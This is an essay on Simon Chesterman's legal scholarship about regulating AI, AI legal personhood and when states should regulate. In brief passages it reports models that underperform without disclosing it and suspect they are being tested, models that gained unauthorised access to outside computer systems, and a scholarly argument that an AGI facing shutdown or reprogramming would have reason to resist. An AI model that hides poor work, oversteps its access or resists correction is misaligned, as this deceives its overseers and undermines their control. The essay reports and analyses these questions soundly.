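# Simon Chesterman on regulating AI and the limits of the law

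## The argument of "We, the Robots?"

Simon Chesterman is a law professor at the National University of Singapore who writes on how governments can regulate artificial intelligence. He argues that existing law can handle most uses of AI, that AI systems should not at present become legal persons, and that a few dangers call for an international agency. He sets out these views most fully in *We, the Robots?*, a book that Cambridge University Press published in 2021.

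Chesterman came to AI from international law. According to Just Security's profile, *Simon Chesterman*, he is David Marshall Professor and Vice Provost for educational innovation at NUS, founding dean of NUS College, and Senior Director of AI Governance at AI Singapore, a national research programme. He was dean of the law faculty from 2012 to 2022. His earlier books covered humanitarian intervention, United Nations missions that governed territories after a state had collapsed, private military companies, and the powers that intelligence agencies claimed in response to terrorism. All of them concern public authority, the power that officials exercise on behalf of a political community and are accountable to it for. They examine what happens to that power in a crisis or when a government hands its work to someone else. *We, the Robots?* considers what happens when the work is handed to a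 machine.

*We, the Robots?* has nine chapters in three parts. Part I, "Challenges", gives a chapter each to three features of AI systems that Chesterman thinks strain existing law: speed, autonomy (acting with little human direction) and opacity (acting in ways that are hard to explain). Part II, "Tools", examines responsibility, personality and transparency. Part III, "Possibilities", turns to new rules, new institutions and the use of AI to regulate AI. Chesterman defines regulation as public control of a set of activities. This includes statutes, taxes, accreditation and supervised self-regulation, provided that a body with some connection to the state backs them. He wants to prevent activities that a public body would normally oversee from escaping all public oversight because a machine now carries them out. States therefore have to do the regulating, but no state can manage it alone,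 and the two that lead in the technology, China and the United States, are for different reasons among the most wary of international constraint.

### Speed, autonomy and opacity

Speed can make lawful conduct dangerous. Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, gives the example of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points, almost a tenth of its value, within 15 minutes. Most share prices had recovered by three o'clock. US regulators traced the fall to a mutual fund's sale of futures contracts, which high-frequency trading programs bought and resold to one another, at one point trading more than 27,000 contracts in fourteen seconds. Exchanges have since looked for ways to slow or halt such trading. Chesterman regards many of the questions raised by speed as practical rather than conceptual, though he doubts that such measures will be enough.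 Pricing software is a harder case. Competition law has traditionally focused on whether there was a meeting of minds, but programs that respond to each other's prices within moments can keep prices high without any agreement.

Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, objects that lawyers treat autonomy as a single quality. He distinguishes three problems, which became the book's three "lenses": practicality, morality and legitimacy.

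Practicality concerns managing the risks of a new technology. Chesterman's example is an Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's software classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It registered the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled that function to avoid erratic driving, and the safety driver had most likely been streaming a television show. Morality concerns acts that perhaps no machine should perform, however well it performs them, such as a weapon deciding to kill. Better insurance would not resolve that objection. Legitimacy concerns public bodies that let algorithms decide people's rights and obligations, and so risk treating those people as means rather than ends.

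Speed raises mostly practical questions, while autonomy raises questions under all three lenses. Opacity does too, as Chesterman (2020) analyses it in *Through A Glass, Darkly*. He starts with Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison, citing among other things a high-risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The vendor treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the program had arrived at the score. A court order can deal with this kind of secrecy, and expert witnesses can deal with mere complexity. The new difficulty is machine-learning systems whose workings nobody can explain in terms a human would follow. Opacity of any sort can hide poor decisions, such as those based on unexamined bad data, and unlawful ones, such as those that turn on race. For some decisions, including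 a court's, opacity is itself a defect, because the court's authority rests on reasons that the public can inspect.

### What existing law can do, and what it leaves over

The book's central claim, stated most directly in a companion article, *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021), is that existing state institutions and norms can regulate most applications of AI. They do so by attributing what an AI system does to a person or company. A driverless car is not a legal person, so the law turns to its owner, operator or manufacturer and applies existing doctrines such as negligence, product liability and strict liability (which needs no proof of fault), with insurance to spread the cost. Legislatures amend the occasional outdated rule, such as the requirement that every vehicle have a driver. Securities, transport and data protection regulators use their existing powers, and courts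 adapt the rest of the law case by case.

He attaches two conditions. Someone must be able to attribute the machine's conduct to an existing legal person, and the injured party must be able to meet the burden of proof. The burden of proof is more of an obstacle than his tone suggests, because a law that applies to a machine in principle can still be of little use to a person who cannot see inside it. Loomis argued that COMPAS had counted his sex against him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his sex, although it had already noted that the program's secrecy left some uncertainty about how it used gender.

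An accountability gap arises when an AI system causes harm and the law can hold no person or company responsible. One example would be a harmful system that operates across borders and has no identifiable owner. Herzberg's death was not obviously such a case, because the difficulty there was that too many parties could have been responsible. Chesterman wants AI systems to disclose that they are machines and to carry some means of identifying the person behind them, with forensic work to trace those that do not. He concedes that tracing may prove impossible, which is one reason he proposes an international agency. He rejects closing the gap by making the machine itself a legal person.

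Chesterman argues that some decisions must stay with officials even where there is no gap to close. The South China Morning Post's review, *When AI goes wrong who's to blame*, highlights the book's comparison with mercenaries, whom states came to distrust for their motives as well as their inefficiency, and its conclusion that "inherently governmental" functions "cannot be conferred to contractors, machines, or anyone else". Chesterman (2022), in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, an article version of the last chapter, applies this to courts. A program trained on past judgments forecasts what a court would do, but deciding a case requires weighing disputed values and having someone take responsibility for the result. He therefore concludes that even a machine more efficient and consistent than human judges should not replace them. Machines may make many lesser decisions, but we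 should give them final discretion only when we are also ready to hand over political control.

During the Loomis appeal, Wisconsin's lawyer made a good reply to concerns about opaque algorithms: nobody knows what goes on in a judge's head either. Juries also give no reasons for their verdicts. Research that Chesterman cites found data-driven risk assessments superior to professional judgement, so a defendant might fairly ask why he should accept a worse decision just because a human made it. Chesterman answers that judges must give reasons that a higher court can overturn, and that a judge guides the jury and can often set aside an unreasonable verdict. Doctors prescribe treatments that no one fully understands, but the results justify those treatments. The disagreement is over whether a good result is enough to justify a public decision. Chesterman's position is strongest where people dispute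 what a good result would be, as in sentencing, and weakest where the answer can be checked, such as whether a claimant's income falls below a threshold.

A further difficulty is that lawyers and judges in a Canadian survey Chesterman cites favoured risk tools partly because the tools made them less likely to be blamed for what followed. An official who signs whatever the program recommends exercises very little discretion, despite appearing to.

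### Explanations, self-monitoring and an ombudsperson

European law tries to reduce opacity by requiring some transparency. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Chesterman, writing in 2020, thought this right was much too limited. Under official guidance, the phrase covered the consequences of the processing but created no duty to explain a particular decision. The right applies to automated processing, so it does not directly cover an official who takes advice from an opaque program. The GDPR also exempts the prevention and prosecution of crime, so it would not have helped Loomis.

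A right that individuals must invoke has a deeper flaw because it helps only people who know that a machine has harmed them and have the energy to ask. Chesterman expects it to become a formality, like consent to online terms. He recalls that more than 7,000 customers of the British retailer GameStation signed away their immortal souls by accepting its April Fool's Day conditions. He trusts ordinary administrative law more for public decisions. Officials who may not delegate a decision to a third party may not delegate it to a program either, and a court can strike down a decision for which nobody can give reasons. The book also proposes impact assessments, audits and an ombudsperson, which do not depend on a complaint.

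Chesterman also gives machines a role in their own supervision, which he calls regulation by AI. It works by "design" and by "debugging". Design means writing the rules into the software, through limits on what it can do, an off switch and an audit trail. Debugging means treating a failure as air-crash investigators treat a crash, by reading the recorder and finding the fault so that engineers can repair it. Any legal penalty falls on the people responsible. He also suggests that a system could investigate itself, checking its own conduct for bias "with a degree of candour not possible with humans". But he will not rely on this alone, because self-regulation by AI has much the same limits as self-regulation by industry, and it would be odd to forbid the delegation of public authority to machines and then leave the machines to enforce the ban.

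Chesterman proposes an ombudsperson to deal with harms and injustices from AI that existing institutions cannot prevent or resolve. The term "ombudsperson" is Scandinavian in origin and refers to an official whom the state appoints to represent the public's interests. The office would be independent of government and industry, partly to avoid regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It would hear complaints and could also open its own inquiries, so it could act even if the victim did not know about the harm. It could compel cooperation and obtain documents, including privileged ones. Proceedings might be confidential, but the office could publish the outcome and recommend changes to practice, policy or legislation. The recommendations would not be binding, but the legislature or other body that received them should have to give reasons for refusing.

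Much of the ombudsperson's daily work would be referring cases to the right agency. It is doubtful that the office could prevail against a large AI company. Chesterman admits that public agencies struggle to match private expertise, and his ombudsperson would have to rely on publicity rather than the fines a regulator might impose. He cites as a precedent national security, another secretive field, where handling complaints informally has occasionally worked better than going to court.

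### The reviews, and the view from 2026

Hitoshi Nasu published the first academic review of the book in the *Asian Journal of International Law* in 2021. The most searching review is *We the Robots?* (2022), by Roger Brownsword, a law professor at King's College London, in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*. Brownsword liked the book but thought its storyline might puzzle readers. Part I describes three worrying features of AI, and he complains that Part II answers them "somewhat obliquely". He also wonders why, if the law is in such good shape, so much work has to go into saying so.

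The three lenses of practicality, morality and legitimacy explain how the argument fits together better than the chapter titles do. Chapter 7 sorts the possible rules into managed risks, red lines (activities that the law prohibits outright) and process legitimacy. Chapter 8 then looks to industry standards for the risks, a global agency for the red lines, and states for the protection of public authority. The lenses therefore connect a problem such as the driverless car to the institution that ought to deal with it. Part II fits less well, because responsibility, personality and transparency match neither the features nor the lenses. Chesterman needs to show that most law works in order to say which problems are left.

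In *We, the Robots?* (2022), a review for the Society for Computers and Law, Darren Grayson Chng recommended the book to policymakers but wished it said more about which regulatory models countries use and which of them work. Chapter 6 compares transparency law in the EU, France, the United States, Canada and elsewhere, but transparency is only one regulatory tool, and Chng was asking about whole systems. A review of the same title from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called process legitimacy perhaps Chesterman's most original idea, but found nothing "groundbreakingly novel" overall and faulted him for neglecting public education. Chesterman partly addresses this last criticism when he discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own. He writes that even sophisticated decision-makers find it hard to distinguish the software's prompting from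 their own choices.

Abbott (2022), in *We, the Robots?*, raised no objection and called the book's road map for regulators "one worth following". He thought the subject had become more timely because AI had advanced so far since the book's publication. In 2022, Cruise launched a commercial driverless car service in San Francisco, and DALL-E 2 was producing saleable images at scale. In his words, the view that it is too early to regulate with AI in mind "now appears Luddite". Chesterman similarly warns in his introduction that Facebook and Uber shaped whole markets before the law caught up. Some of the book's premises about the technology are now dated, however.

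The book confines itself to "narrow" AI, systems built for specific tasks, and treats general AI as a conceivable future; the article on speed called it science fiction for the time being. By late 2026 a single commercial model can draft a contract, write software, prove theorems and work for long stretches as an agent, so the leading systems no longer fit the narrow category. This makes the claim about existing law harder to sustain, because that claim depends on having a transport regulator for the car and a securities regulator for the trading program, and no single regulator covers a general-purpose model. The argument about legitimacy is unaffected, because Chesterman already accepts that the machine may decide better. He also wrote that China was, or soon would be, the dominant actor in AI, but in 2026 the strongest public models are American.

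Of Chesterman's assumptions, the one that has held up worst is that AI systems will report honestly on themselves. Developers and government testers have found models that do poor work without disclosing it, and models whose output includes suspicions that they are being tested. Chesterman noted in a footnote that some systems learn to cheat. His idea of audit logs has held up better than his idea of self-reporting machines, because a log of a system's actions does not depend on the system's own account of them.

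Chesterman has himself revised one premise of the book. In an interview with APIEx (2025), a professional body for expert witnesses, he stood by the six principles he had found across the many AI guidelines of 2016 to 2021 (human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy) and added sustainability. But he now counted the shift of power from public to private hands among the main obstacles to governing AI. He said a university that had built something like ChatGPT would have had to take it through ethics panels, while companies released their models almost as an experiment on the public. Governments can meet and talk, he said, "but that is not where the action is". This changes the book's argument more than any advance in AI since then, because the book gives states the primary responsibility.

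## Should AI systems be legal persons?

One apparent remedy for an accountability gap is to let the victim sue the machine. That would require giving the machine legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki 2023) describes two main categories of person in Western legal systems. Natural persons are human beings, from birth onwards. Juridical persons, which Kurki calls artificial persons, are non-human entities such as companies and states. India has also given legal personality to a temple, and New Zealand to a river. The rights and duties of legal persons vary. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights without duties, and American companies have many constitutional protections but not the right against self-incrimination.

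*Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) accepts that most legal systems could create a category of AI persons, since a state can make almost anything a legal person, but argues that the arguments for doing so do not show that they should. Some of those arguments are instrumental, based on the usefulness of granting personality. Others are inherent, based on what the entity is and deserves. Chesterman complains that advocates slide between the two, beginning with a comparison to companies and ending with machines that resemble people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), a draft chapter from January 2026, restates the thesis more bluntly, saying that most legal systems could confer personality on AI, that none must, and that all should at present refrain.

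### Someone to sue, and someone to pay

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would have to make good any damage they caused. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a tool of its maker, owner or user. If a system that learns from experience injures someone in a way nobody programmed or foresaw, the victim must work out whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the operator was at fault, and may be unable to prove it against any of them. An electronic person would be a single defendant, liable for whatever the system did. The idea still has supporters. Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR on legal scholars who think it may soon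 be necessary to take legal action against the AI as well as the company that made it.

To pay damages, an electronic person would need to be able to own property, and probably to make contracts so that it could earn some. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that US business law already allows something close to this. A person forms a limited liability company, adds an AI system as a member and then resigns, which leaves the company with no human members. Chesterman calls this a "somewhat tortured" reading of the law, but thinks it suggests how legal personality might adapt.

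Theories of the company do not rule out legal personality for AI systems either. The aggregate theory treats a company as shorthand for the contracts its members could have made one by one. It suits AI badly, because an AI system has no members. The fiction and concession theories hold that a company is a person because the state chooses to treat it as one, usually for a policy purpose such as encouraging enterprise. Chesterman thinks these theories come closest to what legislatures and courts do, and they could cover AI systems. Realists believe that a company exists independently before the law recognises it. A few of them also regard it as a moral person, which introduces the idea that an entity might deserve personality.

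Chesterman replies that the gaps are often smaller than advocates suppose. Trading programs have long made contracts with one another on behalf of the firms that run them, and the law handles these contracts without treating the programs as persons. His main objection is to the comparison with companies. A company is a group of human beings and acts through them, whereas an AI system is something that human beings make. A judgment against a company affects people who can change what it does, but a judgment against an AI system may affect nobody, while the makers and users who would have paid under existing law escape liability. They would then have a strong incentive to shift their risks to the AI system. Limited liability already carries this danger. Lawmakers accept the danger because limited liability encourages investment, but they add safeguards, such as letting courts "pierce the corporate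 veil" and hold the people behind an abusive company liable.

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car that is its own legal person and owns $100,000 causes a crash that does $2 million of harm.

- **Maker liability.** The manufacturer pays the full $2 million, if the victim can prove the case, and has a strong reason to fix the fault.
- **Personality alone.** If the car's liability replaces the manufacturer's, the car pays $100,000 and the victim bears the other $1.9 million. The manufacturer loses at most what it put into the car.
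- **Personality with compulsory insurance.** If the policy covers the whole loss, the victim recovers $2 million. The cost returns as premiums to whoever pays for the car, and the manufacturer feels it only if the insurer can charge it more or sue it.

If an AI system with legal personality were insured, the insurance would compensate the people it harmed, and a legislature could require the owner or manufacturer to buy that insurance without making the system a legal person. Chesterman makes much the same point about a central compensation fund, which he thinks would make legal personality "a mere formality".

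Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank identifies two further problems in a paper whose abstract Solum (2026) reproduced in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them, each with very little capital. Many would also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once. If the fault in the illustration struck 500 identical cars, they would have $50 million between them to cover $1 billion of harm, and an insurer that had expected accidents to happen independently might fail as well. But Zucca also finds that, under current liability rules, a model's developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. That weakens Chesterman's case for relying on those rules, since the victim cannot count on recovering full damages from the manufacturer.

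Whether legal personality shifts liability or fills a gap depends largely on what the legislature does with the maker's existing liability. A statute could leave that liability intact and let the victim sue both the maker and the car. Nobody would then escape liability, but the car would add only $100,000 to what the victim could already claim. Personality would help more where no maker or owner is liable, but nobody is likely to have funded a system that has no traceable owner. The instrumental case for personality is therefore strongest for a system that has earned its own assets, which a court could seize. For systems now in use, Chesterman would back up traceability with strict duties of oversight and financial security against possible harm.

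Some writers would go beyond civil claims and put robots on trial, with reprogramming or destruction as the sentence. Chesterman sees no great legal obstacle, since states already convict companies, but he expects little benefit. A conviction might satisfy the victim's wish for retribution, but the state can prevent a dangerous system from doing further harm by recalling the product or revoking a licence. Fines deter companies because human managers respond to them. They would deter an AI system only if it were programmed to seek economic gain without regard to the criminal law. Rehabilitation does not require a criminal court either, since engineers can correct the program without one.

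### What a machine might deserve

The inherent case starts from the history of natural persons. Slaveholders bought and sold human beings as property. For centuries, English law followed the rule Blackstone summarised as "husband and wife are one person, and the husband is that person". Political struggle widened the category of persons, and an advocate for AI can ask whether machines should be included next. Chesterman wrote in 2020 that refusing to recognise synthetic beings of comparable moral worth might one day show us to be prejudiced. But he warns that equating present AI systems with oppressed people trivialises what those people achieved.

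Animals are a closer test because they are known to exist. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, sued in New York for the release of four captive chimpanzees, citing their self-awareness and autonomy. An appeal court did not dispute those qualities, but refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, which it thought had to accompany rights. Chesterman finds this reason curious, since infants and people in comas cannot bear duties either and are still persons. Kurki makes the same objection about young children. When New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal, one of its judges, Eugene Fahey, wrote of the chimpanzee that "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing". Chesterman thinks the failure to extend rights even to our nearest evolutionary relatives "bodes ill" for AI.

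Chesterman also thinks people are poor judges of what a machine is like inside. Neil Richards and William Smart coined the term "android fallacy" for treating a machine as human because it looks or acts human. In experiments, people credited machines with moral sense because the machines had a humanoid shape, spoke naturally or merely had a name. Chesterman accepts that legislators may eventually protect "social robots" from cruelty, as they protect animals. Such laws would reflect human feelings about the robots and would not make the robots persons.

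The most practical version of the inherent case concerns authorship and invention, because a human who did the same work would own it. Lawmakers usually justify copyright and patents as incentives, but a machine needs no incentive, only electricity, as the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson wrote in 1986. The law can also protect a machine's work without making the machine a person. In December 2019, a Chinese court protected a financial report written by Tencent's Dreamwriter program, but the protection went to Tencent. British legislation of 1988 likewise treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

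In 2019 the American inventor Stephen Thaler filed patent applications in Britain, the United States and at the European Patent Office that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. All three offices refused them. The British office accepted that DABUS had created the inventions but said the law required a human inventor. The European office rejected any analogy with employees because machines are "owned", not employed. South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications. He lost in the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 2022 and in the UK Supreme Court in 2023. Chesterman, writing before these court rulings, noted that the offices had relied on the wording of statutes. He suspected that lawmakers who still prefer human creativity may eventually have to admit that they do so because they are human.

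### Four options for superintelligence, and the American bans

In a 2026 chapter, Chesterman sets out four options for states if machines come to exceed human ability in almost every field. States could legislate for human exclusivity, reserving legal personality for human beings and their institutions. They could prohibit the creation of self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could give AI systems agency status without personhood in limited areas such as trading or logistics, so that a system acts for a human being but never in its own name. Or they could adopt an international charter to stop one country from unsettling the rest by granting or denying recognition.

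Chesterman does not choose one. He proposes "guardianship today, openness tomorrow", under which AI systems remain property for now, their makers are responsible for harm and their users for misuse, but "the door should not be sealed". Agency status fits this best. It also resembles *peculium*, the Roman arrangement under which a slave with no legal personality could do business as more than his master's agent. Chesterman thinks slavery law is a poor model for AI, although this objection has less force while AI systems are only tools.

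Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho was the first, in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), an article in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, recounts how the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee became the fourth in April 2026, with an act that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person", according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Oklahoma's House passed a similar ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation.

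Many sponsors of bills against AI personhood share Chesterman's concern about liability. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported on a planned bill to stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. A ban on AI personhood may not achieve this on its own, because a company controlled by an AI system could still be a legal person. Ohio's pending bill goes further. According to Strohacker's (2025) *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, it would make users liable and bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business, which would seem to close Bayern's route.

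The bans fit the first half of Chesterman's formula better than the second. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) that none of them expires or provides for scientific review. He would add a ten-year limit, or a duty to reconsider if a body such as the US National Academies found that the science had materially changed. The bans are not necessarily permanent, since legislatures can repeal them, but until they do, courts in those states cannot respond to new evidence case by case. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it encroaches on the courts' powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

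### Legal coherence and human safety

Two recent arguments for giving some AI systems legal status do not depend on consciousness. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) ask which status would least damage the law's coherence, meaning how well its rules make sense together. They compare treating AI as an object, giving it a "fictional" personality like a company's, and giving it a "legal identity" like a human being's. A state creates fictional persons for its own purposes and can dissolve them, whereas it recognises legal identity, which carries basic rights that the state may not remove at will.

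They agree with Chesterman that AI systems should remain objects for now, but they expect that classification to produce contradictions as machines become more human-like. People may want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, and nobody can do these things with an object. They tentatively conclude that legal identity would suit a small class of advanced systems, and that a corporate form would neither last nor lead to legal identity. They also expect hybrid statuses to fail, citing slavery, in which the law treated people as persons for some purposes and as property for others. This challenges Chesterman's view that personality can come in degrees. However, their argument relies on a prediction about how people will behave, and a legislature might decide that it is coherent to refuse to let anyone marry a robot.

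Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue from human self-interest. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under present law, such a system would be the property of the company that made it. If its goals differed from the company's, the company would want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Threats of punishment would add little deterrence, because the system already expects to be switched off, and a promise never to switch it off would not be credible.

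Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them, so that humans and AGIs can strike a long series of ordinary bargains, such as computing power in return for a cure for a disease. An example with invented numbers shows how trade could remove the reason to attack. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose trade adds 5 to each side's payoff when both hold back. Each gets 8 from peace and only 4 from breaking it, so neither has a reason to attack a peaceful opponent. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, and the peace would fail if an AGI could gain more than 8 by winning. They acknowledge that the rights are no panacea.

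In 2020, Chesterman considered a related idea, that bringing AI systems into the legal order might teach a later superintelligence to respect that order. He treated it as a thought experiment and warned that a machine we had treated well might not treat us well in return. Salib and Goldstein need the machine only to gain more from trade than from conflict, not to be grateful. They also have an answer to his complaint about electronic persons that own nothing, because an AGI that earned property would have something to lose. But its maker would give up some control over it. Hoel and Aguirre count loss of control among the dangers of AI personhood in *The Rights Monster* (2026), and Chesterman fears the surrender of human judgement to machines. His dispute with Salib and Goldstein is therefore mainly about whether humans could keep control of an AGI without offering it anything, rather than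 about who pays for a crash.

Consciousness remains central to the inherent case. Chesterman would reconsider if a machine demonstrably experienced the world, felt obligation and could explain why it acted. He is confident that none does, writing that machines "do not suffer; they simulate response". But he also describes consciousness as something "we do not yet understand even in ourselves", which makes that confidence hard to justify. The android fallacy is a reason to discount a machine's description of its own pain. Without an accepted theory of consciousness, it is unclear what else would count as a demonstration, so even a conscious machine might fail his test.

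Some researchers instead study how the systems work internally. The Regulatory Review piece describes work published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its researchers found emotion-like representations that influence a model's behaviour, but cautioned that the findings do not show whether the model feels anything. Hoel and Aguirre argue, based on architecture, that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. They add that even a conscious frontier system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because such systems increasingly work as swarms. This kind of evidence does not depend on what a system says about itself, but interpreting it still requires a theory of which structures matter.

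Chesterman's position is easier to defend as a rule about the burden of proof. He would withhold legal personality from AI systems until there is evidence that they merit it, because recognizing them by mistake could let companies avoid paying for real injuries. A critic can reply that wrongly denying personality would also harm the systems denied it, and that they would have no standing to complain. Chesterman is open to recognizing AI systems in the future and names the qualities that would justify it, but he does not explain how anyone could detect those qualities.

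## When states should regulate, and what Singapore does

Governments must decide whether to write new rules for AI, and when. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, argues that for a new technology the real question is when. Most governments had only issued statements of principle, and he thinks several of the six common principles add little. The principles of accountability, non-discrimination and privacy mostly require companies to obey existing laws. Human control and transparency could require more than current law does, and he would back those two with binding rules.

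### Why governments wait

In 1980 David Collingridge, then at Aston University in Birmingham, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could control it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. Chesterman's example is the car. A British Royal Commission studied the risks of motoring in 1906, when people thought the main one was dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and governments struggle to reduce them. The European Union's AI Act has run into the same problem. A draft circulated in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act came into force in 2024. But some duties on high-risk systems, such as keeping activity logs, start only in late 2027, according to Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging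 regulations to rein in AI harms?*

Governments also fear driving innovation elsewhere. Chesterman notes that when the United States restricted stem cell research in 2001, its researchers fell behind those in other countries. In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but it later replaced the law with a narrower one. Chee reports that observers saw the change as a response to industry complaints and a federal threat to withhold funding.

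Small countries have another reason to hold back. In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Chesterman calls soft rules or inaction "a rational approach for smaller jurisdictions", which have to take rules that others make. A company would lose little revenue by leaving a small market. Han-Wei Liu, a law professor at Singapore Management University, disputes the "rule-taker" label in an article whose abstract Solum (2026) reproduced in *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN*. Vietnam has passed Southeast Asia's first comprehensive AI statute, and Thailand has drafted a bill. Liu's examples show that such countries can write their own rules, but they don't show whether those countries can make a foreign developer change its model. Vietnam, with about 100 million people, also has more bargaining power than Singapore.

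Under the precautionary principle, governments act against serious harms before the science is settled. Chesterman thinks people invoke it too freely. How often driverless cars will fail may be uncertain, but the harm is familiar, and regulators can weigh it against the harm human drivers cause. The objection to machines that decide to kill is moral and does not depend on uncertainty. Only the prospect of general AI acting against its makers involves real doubt about both the nature and the likelihood of the harm. Even so, in 2023 he considered a halt to research on general AI excessive, because the technology seemed far off and one country's ban would not bind another.

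The other response is "masterly inactivity", a phrase from nineteenth-century British policy on Afghanistan. Chesterman adds that Britain's involvement there ended in humiliating defeat. He thinks waiting makes sense if officials use the time to watch the market, work with industry on standards, or set up regulatory sandboxes. These let companies try a product on real customers with guidance from the regulator and less risk of enforcement. Britain pioneered them for financial technology in 2016. A government that merely waits shifts responsibility to judges, who make rules in whatever order disputes reach them and only after something has gone wrong. Chesterman concludes that masterly inactivity "is not a strategy", though it may give a government time to develop one.

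Chesterman gives governments few signs for judging when to stop waiting and regulate. The most definite is a clearer path to general AI, at which point he would make kill switches and similar controls mandatory. By that test, the time for waiting has probably passed. Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, reports that between July and September 2026 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained access to outside computer systems without permission. American lawmakers have since proposed a compulsory kill switch, but the White House still favours light regulation.

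### Four routes to regulation

In the Just Security essay Chesterman lists four ways to deal with the problems that existing law leaves over.

A government can extend its data protection law, as the EU did when it included automated processing in the GDPR. This suits harms that involve personal data, such as profiling, but a program that trades futures may use no personal data. A government can also legislate sector by sector, as several countries have done for driverless cars, financial technology and medical devices. Chesterman expected this approach to gain the most traction, but again it is poorly suited to general-purpose models.

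The third route is one general law. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, from spam filters, which face no specific requirements, to systems that manipulate people, which it bans. Legislators then have to define AI, and a definition broad enough for future systems can also cover a lot of ordinary software.

The last route is to control computing hardware. Chips are physical objects that officials can inspect, so a state could license their use much as it licenses work with dangerous pathogens. The most prominent example is the American export controls that limit China's access to high-performance chips, though these are motivated at least as much by rivalry as by safety. Hardware controls also do little to restrict a model after its release.

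### The tragedy of AI governance

Even when the legal tools exist, those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in constraining it. Chesterman calls this mismatch between leverage and interest the "tragedy of AI governance". Companies could hold back a risky model, but they profit from releasing it. States could compel companies to hold it back, but they fear losing the industry. Users have the most interest in constraining AI because they bear much of the risk, yet they have almost no say.

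He traces the problem to a shift of research from universities to companies. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. The number of AI researchers on university faculties had barely risen since 2006, while industry positions had grown eightfold. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry had risen from about 20 to about 70 per cent in two decades.

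These figures are several years old, and they measure who builds AI rather than who can regulate it. Private companies also make aircraft and medicines, and states regulate both closely. The shift matters more if it leaves officials without the expertise or money to challenge a company. Chesterman makes that argument in *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on three books about technology and power. He describes government lawyers in antitrust and intellectual property cases as "hopelessly outgunned".

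In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI companies should slow the rate at which they advance their models, and Lee reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. This only partly complicates the claim that companies have no interest in limits, because a company may want every developer to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. The state's reluctance therefore matters, and President Trump rejected the calls. Chesterman also suspects that large companies that ask for regulation hope friendly rules will raise their competitors' costs.

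In *Silicon Sovereigns* Chesterman considers three ways to change who has leverage. The mildest is for users to organise. One user has almost no power over a technology company, but privacy movements persuaded some companies to treat data protection as a selling point. In 2023 striking Hollywood writers sought to confine AI to assisting with scripts, though unlike most chatbot users, they had a union and could stop production. Chesterman also wants companies to disclose how much electricity and water their systems consume, so that users can take this into account. He doubts that such market pressure will be enough.

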